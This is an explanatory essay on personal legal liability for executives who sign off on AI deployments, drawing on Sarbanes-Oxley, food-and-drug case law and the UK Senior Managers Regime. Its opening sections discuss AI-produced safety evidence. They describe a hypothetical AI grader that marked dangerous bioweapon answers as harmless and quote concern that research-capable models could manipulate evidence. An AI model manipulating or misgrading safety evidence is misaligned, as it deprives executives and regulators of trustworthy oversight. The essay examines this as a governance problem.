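# Executive sign-off under personal penalty for AI deployment

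## What does it mean to sign off under personal penalty?

Executive sign-off under personal penalty is a legal arrangement in which a named person at a company certifies a statement, or takes charge of an area of business, and risks a fine, a ban from the industry or prison if the statement proves false or something goes wrong in that area. The best-known versions cover company accounts, banking, and food and drugs. Lawmakers have since proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. There, the decision is whether to release a model, and the statement is roughly that the model is safe enough or that its developer followed the safety rules. The threat of personal punishment is meant to make people take more care over what they sign. It is much less clear whether it has that effect when AI systems produced most of the evidence behind the document.

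Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already requires executive sign-off, but without a personal penalty. Every three to six months, staff experts at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assess the models' catastrophic risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) then receive both the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the deployment plans that depend on it go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. It has to approve the report only when the argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

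The file is large: SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the August 2026 edition at 186 pages. A machine also did part of the checking. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it opened with a disclosure of the obvious conflict of interest, that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. The underlying tests can have the same weakness. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, looks at the document in which Anthropic reported its tests of an earlier model. The evaluators there came largely from the same model family,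 so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. (The post does not claim that the model is unsafe, only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant.)

Such files can also contain ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and did not think the argument adequately supported the conclusion.

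People still draft these reports, but AI systems could run the tests, grade the answers, write up the analysis and check the draft, with the chief executive receiving the finished file shortly before a release. The file would then contain AI-produced safety evidence, meaning test results, grades, analyses or safety arguments about an AI system that were largely the work of AI systems. Anthropic writes in its policy that once models can automate research, they might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at manipulating evidence.

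If the chief executive approves the release and the file turns out to be wrong, no regulator can fine or ban anyone under Anthropic's policy, because the policy is voluntary. A law could change that, and its effect would depend heavily on how the legislature wrote it.

### The five parts of a regime

A law that attaches a personal penalty to a sign-off has to settle five things.

1. Who signs. This can be the chief executive, the finance chief, or whoever holds a particular post.
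2. The content of the statement. The signer may vouch for a fact ("this report is accurate") or for compliance ("we followed the act"), or may only accept a list of things to be in charge of.
3. The mental standard, meaning what the signer must have known or neglected before the penalty applies.
4. The penalty.
5. Who enforces it. Somebody has to notice the failure, have the power to investigate, and choose to bring a case.

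A signature alone supplies only the first two entries. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it leaves the last three entries blank.

What follows depends mostly on which of three standards for the executive's state of mind applies. In a hypothetical case, an executive certifies that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, after an AI grader passed it on every test. After release, it emerges that the grader had been marking dangerous answers as harmless, which the executive did not know.

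A knowledge standard penalises signers only if they knew the statement was false, so she would not be penalised. A reasonable-steps standard penalises signers who fail to do what a competent person in their post would have done. Her case would then depend on whether she asked, for example, how the grader worked or whether anyone had checked a sample of its marks by hand. Under strict liability, she would be penalised for the outcome, whatever she knew or did.

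Three existing or proposed designs combine the parts differently. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its financial reports, to their knowledge. The UK's Senior Managers Regime attaches liability to a job. A bank's senior manager has a written list of responsibilities and must take reasonable care over them at all times, even when there is nothing to sign. Drafts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that never became law, would have required an officer of the developer to swear to compliance with the act under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires wilfully making a material statement that one knows to be false, so the drafts included a knowledge standard.

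### Conviction without knowledge

US food and drug law has a harsher rule that requires no signature. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a violation he neither knew about nor took part in.

The modern doctrine comes from a case about two bottles of medicine. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. In October 1939 and January 1940, the firm filled mail orders from doctors in other states. The government charged that both bottles were misbranded and that one was also adulterated. The appeal court acknowledged in *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co.* that Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment. According to a summary by UNODC, the United Nations crime office, he had only given staff a general instruction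 to fill doctors' orders. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

The appeal court threw out the conviction because it read the statute as covering only the company. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if only companies were fined, firms in an illicit trade would treat the fines as a "license fee". It therefore extended liability to everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment, but declined to define who that was and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. The majority conceded that this could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong, but concluded that Congress had preferred to place the hardship on those who at least had the chance to inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. Justice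 Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew of the shipments.

The statute did exempt a seller from the penalty if he had received the goods in good faith and held a guaranty, signed by an identifiable supplier in the United States, that they were neither adulterated nor misbranded. The Act defined a person as an individual, partnership, corporation or association, so the company that built a grading model could have given such a guaranty, but the model itself could not.

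Thirty years later, the defendant was much further removed from the violations. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found widespread droppings and a gnawed bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again. By March 1972 conditions had improved, but inspectors still found contaminated food.

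The government charged Acme and Park on five counts. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that sanitation was one of many matters he left to "dependable subordinates". When the second letter came, he said, he consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore division was already investigating. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 a count. The maximum penalty for a first offence was a year in prison and $1,000.

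An appeals court reversed Park's conviction because the jury had not had to find any "wrongful action" by Park himself. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). It held that prosecutors establish a basic case by showing that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They need not prove that he knew about the violation. Officers have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place to prevent them.

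The Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he brings some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. Park had not asked the trial judge to instruct the jury on this defence, and the majority seemed to doubt that it would have helped him. They remarked that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses to an elementary standard of cleanliness.

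Lawyers usually classify this as strict liability, which is nearly right. Ignorance of the violation is no defence, and neither is an honest effort to fix it if the officer could have done more. Yet the majority insisted that a "responsible relationship" to the violation implied some blameworthiness. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought that they had described negligence and then upheld jury instructions that did not require it. The difference would matter to an AI executive responsible for a faulty grading model. The impossibility defence might succeed if nobody at the company could have discovered the fault, but probably not if checking a sample by hand would have exposed it.

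| Design | Who signs | Content of the statement | Mental standard | Penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The financial report is accurate, to the signer's knowledge | Knowledge | Civil penalties and bans; prison under a companion section | Securities and Exchange Commission; Justice Department for crimes |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Each senior manager | The areas of business the manager answers for | Reasonable steps | Fine or ban | Financial regulators |
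| SB 1047 drafts | A senior officer of the developer | The developer has complied with the act | Knowledge (perjury) | Criminal penalty for perjury | State prosecutors |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Nobody; it covers officers with authority over the violation | None | Close to strict liability, with an impossibility defence | Fine or prison | Justice Department |

### What the company already pays for

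All four designs add to the company's own liability. A company that causes harm can owe damages to the victims, and regulators and prosecutors can fine it. In the United States, victims usually seek damages for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies that test to AI developers and stresses that following industry custom is not enough. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radio receivers. Few tugs had them at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. By the same logic, an AI company could not defend a careless evaluation just by showing that its competitors were careless too.

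But company liability has two gaps. The first is that a fine can become a business expense, which was the worry in *Dotterweich*, and it falls on shareholders while the manager who made the decision may lose nothing. The second is that the damage can exceed anything the company could pay. Kierans and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where US law caps operators' liability without limiting how much damage an accident can do. Personal penalties address the first gap but not the second, since no executive could pay for a catastrophe either, and Park's $250 fine was not meant to compensate anybody. Their value lies almost entirely in how they change what the signer does before signing.

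### Deterring lies and forcing inquiry

Supporters of personal penalties claim two quite different effects on the signer, and often run them together.

One purpose of the penalty is to deter lies. In this case, the executive knows that something is wrong, because she has seen the failed test or a subordinate has told her about it, but she is tempted to sign anyway to avoid delaying the launch. The threat of prison makes lying riskier for her. She already has the information, so the law only has to stop her from misreporting it.

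A penalty can also force inquiry when the executive does not know that anything is wrong. The file looks clean and she believes it. The penalty helps only if it makes her check, by asking who graded the tests, having somebody rerun a few of them, or sending the file back. She needs time and competence for that as well as a motive, and the problem has to be one she could find by looking.

The mental standards serve these aims unequally. A knowledge standard fits the first aim well, but it punishes only lying, so an honest but incurious signer has little to fear. A reasonable-steps standard bears directly on inquiry, because the regulator will later examine what inquiry the signer made. The doctrine in *Park* goes further still. For example, the government used the 1970 letter to rebut Park's claim that he had justifiably relied on his subordinates. The Philadelphia rodents had put him on notice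 that his system of delegation did not work, so trusting the same system in Baltimore was no excuse. A critical outside review of a safety file, like METR's, could plausibly serve as the same kind of evidence against an AI executive who kept approving reports prepared in the same way.

An AI-produced safety file raises both problems, lying and honest error, but mainly the second. Executives might lie about such a file, and the threat of perjury could deter them. But a chief executive might also read a summary of 186 pages, find every test passed and sincerely agree. If the grading was wrong, she has not lied, so a law that only deters lies would not change what she does. Evidence that a certification law reduced fraud would therefore not show whether it makes signers look harder at what they sign. Showing that would require knowing whether signers under threat check more, and whether their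 checking finds the errors.

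## What must executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley, and has it improved financial reporting?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, had told a House committee that he knew of no accounting practices designed to hide debt. *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley* (Engebretson and Meier, 2011) interprets the Act's certification rule as a direct response to that kind of defence. Since August 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every US public company have had to sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report. In two decades of company accounts, researchers have found only faint signs that signing makes executives look harder at what they sign, and most of those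 signs have other possible explanations.

### The six clauses of section 302

Section 302 does not contain the certification itself. It ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require one by rule, and the SEC's rule took effect on 29 August 2002. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), both officers must certify that:

1. they have reviewed the report;
2. based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make it misleading;
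3. based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects;
4. they are responsible for internal controls (the procedures by which a company records transactions and catches errors), have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have given their conclusions in it;
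5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in those controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls;
6. they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The second and third clauses are the most important parts of the statement, and the only ones limited to what the executive knows. An executive who honestly believes that false accounts are accurate can therefore truthfully certify both. "Fairly present" is still a demanding standard, because the SEC treats it as broader than compliance with accounting rules, and accounts that follow every rule can still mislead.

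The other clauses are about things the signer has done, so she can hardly be honestly mistaken about them. If she never opened the report, her first statement is false even if every number in it is right. The fourth clause matters most to an executive who says nobody told her. She has certified that she designed a system for being told and recently evaluated it, but not that it works. She can report that the controls are ineffective and still comply, and it is hard to distinguish on paper between a sincere but shallow evaluation and a good one.

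### Prison for knowing, repayment regardless

Section 906 of the Act, a criminal provision in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires a second certification from the same two officers. They must certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. This certification has no qualifier about knowledge, but the penalties apply only to a person who certifies "knowing" that the report falls short. That person faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the person also certifies "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

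Both tiers require knowledge, so the difference between them is unclear. The statute does not define "willfully", which courts often interpret in other criminal laws as knowing that one is breaking the law. The section's title refers to a failure to certify, but the penalty clause sets no punishment for an officer who refuses to sign.

Under Section 304, the chief executive and finance chief must repay the company if misconduct leads it to break a financial reporting requirement and it has to correct its accounts as a result. They owe any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. This repayment, called a clawback, applies even if the executives did not know about the misconduct.

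Suppose a sales manager invents customers and the chief executive, who suspects nothing, certifies the results and collects a bonus. She has not violated section 906, but section 304 requires her to repay the bonus. The courts have only partly settled whether she has violated the SEC's rule under section 302.

### Signatures beneath the signature

A chief executive cannot personally check every subsidiary's sales figures, so companies responded to section 302 by asking the people below to sign too, a practice known as sub-certification. A factory's controller might sign for its figures, a divisional finance head might collect these statements and sign for the division, and the finance chief would then rely on the divisional statements. The law does not require sub-certification. Robert Zito, a New York lawyer, attributes the practice in *SOX 302 Certifications* (November 2007) to attorneys,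 accountants and consultants trying to protect the chief executive and finance chief.

The sensible case for it is that each person signs for something she is in a position to know. A controller who would have let a doubtful invoice pass may mention it when somebody puts a form in front of her. The signatures also give the chief executive some basis for her own. (The chain needs somebody at the bottom who knows the facts and can suffer for misstating them, which an AI system that produced the evidence cannot.)

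Subordinates who sign sub-certifications face less legal risk than the forms might suggest. The SEC's certification rule applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and Zito found no case in which the SEC had based a section 302 violation on an inaccurate sub-certification. He did not think the two executives could escape liability merely by pointing to the forms their subordinates had signed. He also doubted that long forms in broad legal language were useful.

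Zito's example of failure is Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company. The SEC alleged that its senior executives exploited a loophole in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, to collect extra payments meant for unusually sick patients. Tenet's gross revenues rose 118 per cent while its costs rose 16.5 per cent. When an analyst worked out where the money came from and Tenet eventually admitted it, the shares lost about half their value. The accused executives had signed sub-certifications, but they were also mainly responsible for preparing the accounts. Tenet settled for $10 million without admitting the allegations. Zito concludes that certification "failed miserably" there. A chain of signatures is clearly poor protection against a scheme run by the people who sign, but one failure does not show that the practice is useless, since nobody hears about the frauds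 it prevents.

### Scrushy and the difficulty of proving knowledge

In June 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to face a criminal trial for false certification, on all 36 counts. Scrushy had run HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five finance chiefs who had served under him pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud and kept it from him.

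Four years after a criminal jury acquitted Scrushy, an Alabama judge in a shareholders' lawsuit found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The judge needed only to find the claim more likely than not, whereas the jury had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittal illustrates how hard it can be to prove in a criminal trial that an executive knew about a fraud, even with five insiders who said he did, but it does not mean that certification is worthless.

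### What Jensen settled and left open

The SEC can also bring civil cases, where it has less to prove. The best example took 11 years from the first disputed accounts to the final judgment.

Peter Jensen founded Basin Water, a California company that made water treatment units for towns, and Thomas Tekulve was its finance chief. Basin went public in May 2006. The SEC alleged that over the next year and a half, the company reported revenue from conditional or unfinished sales. Basin also allegedly lent money, with no reasonable prospect of repayment, to outside entities that used the loans to buy its equipment. The company later corrected its accounts for 2006 and 2007. In 2011 the SEC sued both men on seven claims, including false certification.

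The judge dismissed the certification claim before trial. He read the rule as requiring officers to file a certification but not giving the SEC a separate claim if the certification was false. The SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014) reports that he rejected the remaining claims after a two-week trial without a jury.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned all of this in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016). It ordered a new trial because the SEC had been entitled to a jury. It also held that the certification rule implicitly requires officers to be truthful, and that they may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". This comes fairly close to a duty to check, since under the dictionary definition the court used, nobody can certify a fact she does not know.

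But the majority declined to decide what state of mind the SEC must prove, because the parties had not argued the point. Judge Bea agreed with the outcome but thought the SEC should have to prove knowledge or at least recklessness. He argued that the word "false" implies some fault, and that every legal basis for liability listed in the SEC's 2002 release on the rule depended on the signer's state of mind. The majority replied that another appeals court had read a neighbouring rule as requiring no guilty state of mind.

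Under Judge Bea's reading, an executive who signs a clean-looking file without asking questions is probably safe unless the danger was so obvious that she must have seen it. Under the other reading, which requires no guilty state of mind, signing without a sufficient basis might itself be a violation. A knowledge standard is the natural reading of section 302's two central clauses, but the Ninth Circuit's language leaves room for something stricter in civil cases.

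On the clawback the court was clear. Section 304 is about the company's misconduct, so executives may have to repay even if they did nothing wrong themselves. (The majority did not define "misconduct". Judge Bea would have required an employee's intentional breach of a law or standard, so that an innocent accounting error would not be enough.)

Jensen settled in September 2017 without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2017) required him to pay a $130,000 penalty and barred him from being an officer or director of a public company for three years. It also required him to repay $1,551,077 under section 304, about 12 times the penalty.

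### A charge that comes with fraud

False certification was one claim among several in Jensen's case, and that appears to be normal. Zito read the SEC's complaints from the Act's first five years and found that the agency typically alleged a fraud and then "piled on" the certification charge. Several cases concerned executives who had allegedly backdated share options, and others involved large accounting irregularities. The SEC showed little interest in certifications that were merely inaccurate. This is one lawyer's reading rather than a statistical count, and it stops in 2007.

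Private investors have also had little success relying on the certification alone. In the United States, shareholders who sue for securities fraud must set out facts that strongly suggest the executive knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. In a 2006 case against NDC Health, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a wrong certification is enough by itself, because every accounting error would then look like fraud. A certification counts as evidence of knowledge or recklessness only if the signer ignored "glaring accounting irregularities" or other red flags. Another court, in a case about the technology company WatchGuard, acknowledged that Congress wanted to stop executives from ignoring problems, but still required the investors to plead facts suggesting that the executive had done so deliberately.

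This pattern limits what certification can do about honest error. If the SEC charges false certification only where it already alleges fraud, the penalty grows somewhat for executives who lie but stays roughly the same for those who sign carelessly. The main exception is the clawback, which requires a restatement and misconduct by someone, though not necessarily the signer.

### How investors reacted to the first oaths

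On 27 June 2002, a month before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their 2001 annual reports and 2002 quarterly reports. Those who could not had to explain why, also under oath. Most companies had until 14 August.

Economists found this order useful to study because it had known dates and an arbitrary revenue threshold. They could use share prices around each oath to test whether investors had learned anything. They usually measure the excess return, which is the change in a company's share price beyond what the market's movement that day would predict.

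*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) summarizes a study by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem of the 688 companies that they counted as facing the August deadline. Share prices did not react significantly whether or not executives certified, and trading volume and volatility changed little. Every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-known accounting problems, so investors learned little from the missing certification. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Yeager in *FSU researcher*, a university news item. He added that certification imposes costs without much benefit. The share-price results don't establish that the benefit is small, because taking an oath could make executives more careful even if it gave investors no new information.

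Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) among the firms under the order. All 40 certified, and on their filing days their shares beat the prediction by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But the first two to file, on 31 July, gained well over 2 per cent, and banks that had not yet filed also rose that day. Hirtle suggests that once two banks had certified, investors expected the others to follow. When she added each bank's excess return on 31 July to its return on its own filing day, the total was between 0.85 and 1 per cent.

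She then checked the next 25 largest banks, which were too small to fall under the order. Their shares did not rise significantly on the same days, although shares of the smaller certifying banks did. The gains also tended to be larger at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to judge. In the following year, analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings differed less from one another.

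The study's main strength is its comparison group, because a general rally in bank shares should have lifted both sets of banks. The headline figure still relies heavily on one day, 31 July, which Hirtle added after the simpler test gave a weak result. Sarbanes-Oxley had become law the day before. The law covered both sets of banks, so it does not easily explain the difference between them, but the timing makes it awkward to rely so much on that day.

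Paul Griffin and David Lont reached a third result by asking a different question. Griffin (2003), in *Certification of Disclosure in Certain Exchange Act Reports*, a letter to the SEC, enclosed their study. They wanted to know whether share prices moved unusually far in either direction. Their measure was

|R_i − R_m| / σ

where R_i is the company's share return on a given day, R_m is the market's return, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two on ordinary days. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a fall of 2 per cent counts as much as a rise of 2 per cent. They compared the results with those for the same companies around similar filings in earlier years.

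Prices moved more than usual when the order took effect, when Congress passed the Act, and when companies first certified. These moves did not necessarily reflect confidence in certification. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost, especially at smaller companies. He warned that lasting uncertainty could make raising money more expensive for companies.

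### Why the share-price studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. If certification raises share prices by 2 per cent at five companies and lowers them by 2 per cent at five others, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 2 per cent. A researcher who measures the average change will report no reaction, while one who measures its average size will report a large one. Similarly, an effect confined to banks could disappear in a sample of nearly 700 companies of every kind.

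But Bhattacharya and his co-authors also looked for unusual movement in either direction, in much the same companies, and did not find it. Griffin and Lont give several reasons. The earlier study measured each day's movement against an average that included the days being tested, which makes those days look more normal. It did not remove the effect of earnings announcements, some of which fell on the same days. It also compared companies that had certified with companies that had not. According to Griffin and Lont, most of the companies that had not certified were late, and their share prices could already have absorbed the news from those that filed first. These criticisms are reasonable, although Griffin and Lont produced the rival result.

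Griffin and Lont counted 695 companies whose certifications were due on 14 August. Of these, 631 filed on time, but only 334 certifications clearly met the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day. Executives had trouble completing a standard form correctly, even though they were under oath and the financial press was tracking the filings.

The three studies disagree, and they measure only what investors thought of the oath. Some of the reports were already public when executives swore to them, so the oath could not have changed how carefully companies prepared them. Testing whether certification improves reporting requires examining the accounts themselves.

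### Whether the accounts improved

Comparing accounts from before and after 2002 cannot easily show whether certification improved them. The Act introduced certification at every US public company at almost the same time, which left no similar group of American companies without it. It also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and required annual assessments of internal controls. Any improvement in 2003 could have come from any of these changes, from investors' alarm after Enron and WorldCom, or from the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

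The outcome is also hard to observe. Engebretson and Meier say that one of the best tests would be to count fraudulent financial statements before and after the rule, but companies hide fraud, and some of it goes undiscovered for years. Counting only discovered frauds could mislead, because better checking could raise the number. Engebretson and Meier instead asked accounting teachers, public accountants, internal auditors, bankers and financial analysts whether they thought certification worked. The teachers were the most positive. The bankers, who rely on financial statements when they lend, had little confidence that certification would improve them. The survey is a useful record of professional opinion, but it cannot establish whether those opinions are right.

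Most other researchers look for statistical signs that managers have manipulated reported profit. Profit includes accruals, which are adjustments for income and costs that have not yet become cash, such as a sale on credit or an estimate of bad debts. Managers have some freedom over these adjustments. Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted amounts as a rough sign of manipulation. An unusual quarter can also produce a large difference without any manipulation.

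In the doctoral dissertation *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, Mastrolia (2009) applied this method to quarterly reports from before and after sections 302 and 906 took effect. Unexplained accruals shrank among companies that had managed their earnings most aggressively, but quality got worse among those that had done little of this. Mastrolia suggests that the rules may restrain the worst offenders most.

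That is plausible, and it fits the idea that certification deters lies, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the law had done nothing. When companies are selected for their extreme figures in one period, chance alone will make many of them look more ordinary in the next, and unusually low figures will tend to rise.

India allows a cleaner comparison because the same companies published both certified and uncertified profits. The Companies Act of 2013 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. In *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, Shette and Kuntluru (2025) examined 4,128 listed companies over the two years before and the two years after the change.

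They looked for managers who round profits up. A company that has earned 19.8 million rupees may be tempted to find another 0.2 million and report 20 million. If many do this, the second digit of reported profits will be zero too often and nine too rarely. Zeros should be a little more common in any case, under a regularity known as Benford's law. It puts the chance that the second digit is d at

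P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d))

which gives about 12 per cent for zero and 8.5 per cent for nine. Before the Act, annual profits departed from these frequencies by a statistically significant amount. Afterwards they did not. Quarterly profits showed no improvement.

Because the quarterly results came from the same companies in the same economy, this is better evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison. But a departure that is significant in one period and not in the next may have shrunk only slightly, so the study needs to test whether the change itself is significant. The Act also tightened the rules for auditors, who audit annual accounts in full but give quarterly results only a limited review, so auditing may explain some of the improvement that Shette and Kuntluru attribute to certification. Finally, somebody who rounds up a figure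 does it deliberately and knows the real one. If certification did reduce rounding up, that is evidence that signing discourages fudging, but not that signers have started looking for other people's mistakes.

### Auditors who sign by name

The closest parallel is a UK law that requires the partner in charge of an audit to sign in her own name. Audit firms traditionally signed in the name of the firm, but the law changed this for financial years beginning from April 2008.

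Joseph Carcello and Chan Li studied a rule that made audit partners sign their reports in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013). After the rule took effect, companies had smaller unexplained accruals, and fewer narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors charged more and issued more qualified opinions, which express reservations about the accounts. The higher fees may reflect more work, but they may also compensate partners for the added personal risk. The first accounts under the rule appeared in 2009, during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict.

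The United States took a milder approach. Since early 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner does not have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Lauren Cunningham and three co-authors compared companies affected by the rule with several control groups and found little evidence that audits had improved. Perhaps signing a report makes partners more careful than being named in a database does. Carcello and Li may also have picked up the effects of the crisis, or American partners may already have been under enough scrutiny that one more form made no difference.

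Neither rule added much of a penalty, and the UK statute specifies that naming the partner exposes her to no extra civil liability. If the British improvement was real, it came mostly from the signature and the publicity rather than from heavier punishment. But an audit partner signs for an audit she led and has the training and staff to test the evidence, whereas a chief executive mostly signs for other people's work, often in a field she does not know well.

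## How does the UK's Senior Managers Regime make named people answerable, including for AI?

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers had chosen not to look because they knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see. If executives are liable only for what they know, they have a reason to avoid finding out. The UK responded by assigning responsibilities to named executives in advance and, when something goes wrong, judging them on what they did as well as what they knew. The Senior Managers Regime began for banks on 7 March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, enforces it alongside the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets.

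Senior managers are liable because of the job they hold, not because they signed something, which in theory gives them good reason to look for problems. However, the regulators have completed few cases, and most of the evidence that the regime changes behaviour comes from the people it governs.

### How the regime divides up responsibility

Before a firm appoints someone to a senior role, such as chief executive or head of risk, it must judge her fit and proper and then get a regulator's approval. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what she will personally be in charge of. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map showing how all the senior managers' duties fit together. Together, the documents are meant to leave no gaps, so that after a failure no executive can plausibly claim that a colleague was responsible.

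Once in the post, she must follow the regulators' conduct rules. Some, such as the duties to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, apply to most staff. Others apply only to senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation, and that they delegate to suitable people and oversee them. Senior managers must also disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about.

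There is also a statutory duty of responsibility. A regulator can take action against a senior manager if:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. she was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

The third condition is the reasonable-steps standard. Under its guidance on the duty, the FCA will consider factors including what the senior manager knew or ought to have known and whether she delegated sensibly. It says it will not judge her with hindsight. The penalty can be a fine or a ban.

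The regime's full name is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Certification has a narrower meaning there than elsewhere in this subject. Each year the firm certifies that an employee below senior level is fit and proper for a job in which she could do serious harm, but the employee herself does not vouch for any facts.

### Why the regulator has to prove its case

The regulator must prove every part of a breach of the duty, including that the manager's steps were not reasonable. Parliament originally put that last burden on the manager in a 2013 act. Once a regulator had shown that a bank broke the rules in her area, she would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps.

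The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversal, and Parliament replaced it with the present duty in 2016, before any regulator had used it. The government was about to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the industry, including thousands of small firms, and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate there. Lawyers had also questioned whether the reversal was compatible with the right to a fair trial. Critics thought ministers had given in to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, argued that the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

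He may have been right about most cases, but the burden of proof matters when there is no record. If a manager approved an AI system after an unrecorded conversation, the regulator would currently have to prove that she had not asked sensible questions, whereas under a reversed burden she would have to prove that she had. Managers have good reason to keep records under either rule, although records can show that a manager followed a process without showing that she thought about the answers.

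A senior manager of a bank commits a separate criminal offence if a decision she took, or failed to stop, causes the bank to fail. She must have been aware at the time that the decision might do so, and her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of her. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. No prosecution is publicly known. The offence requires awareness of the risk, so, like perjury, it would not cover an executive who sincerely trusted a misleading report.

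### Many investigations, few penalties

On 27 April 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The regime was six years old by then, but no regulator had punished anyone for breaking the rules that apply specifically to senior managers. The PRA was the first to do so when it took action against Carlos Abarca in April 2023, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023).

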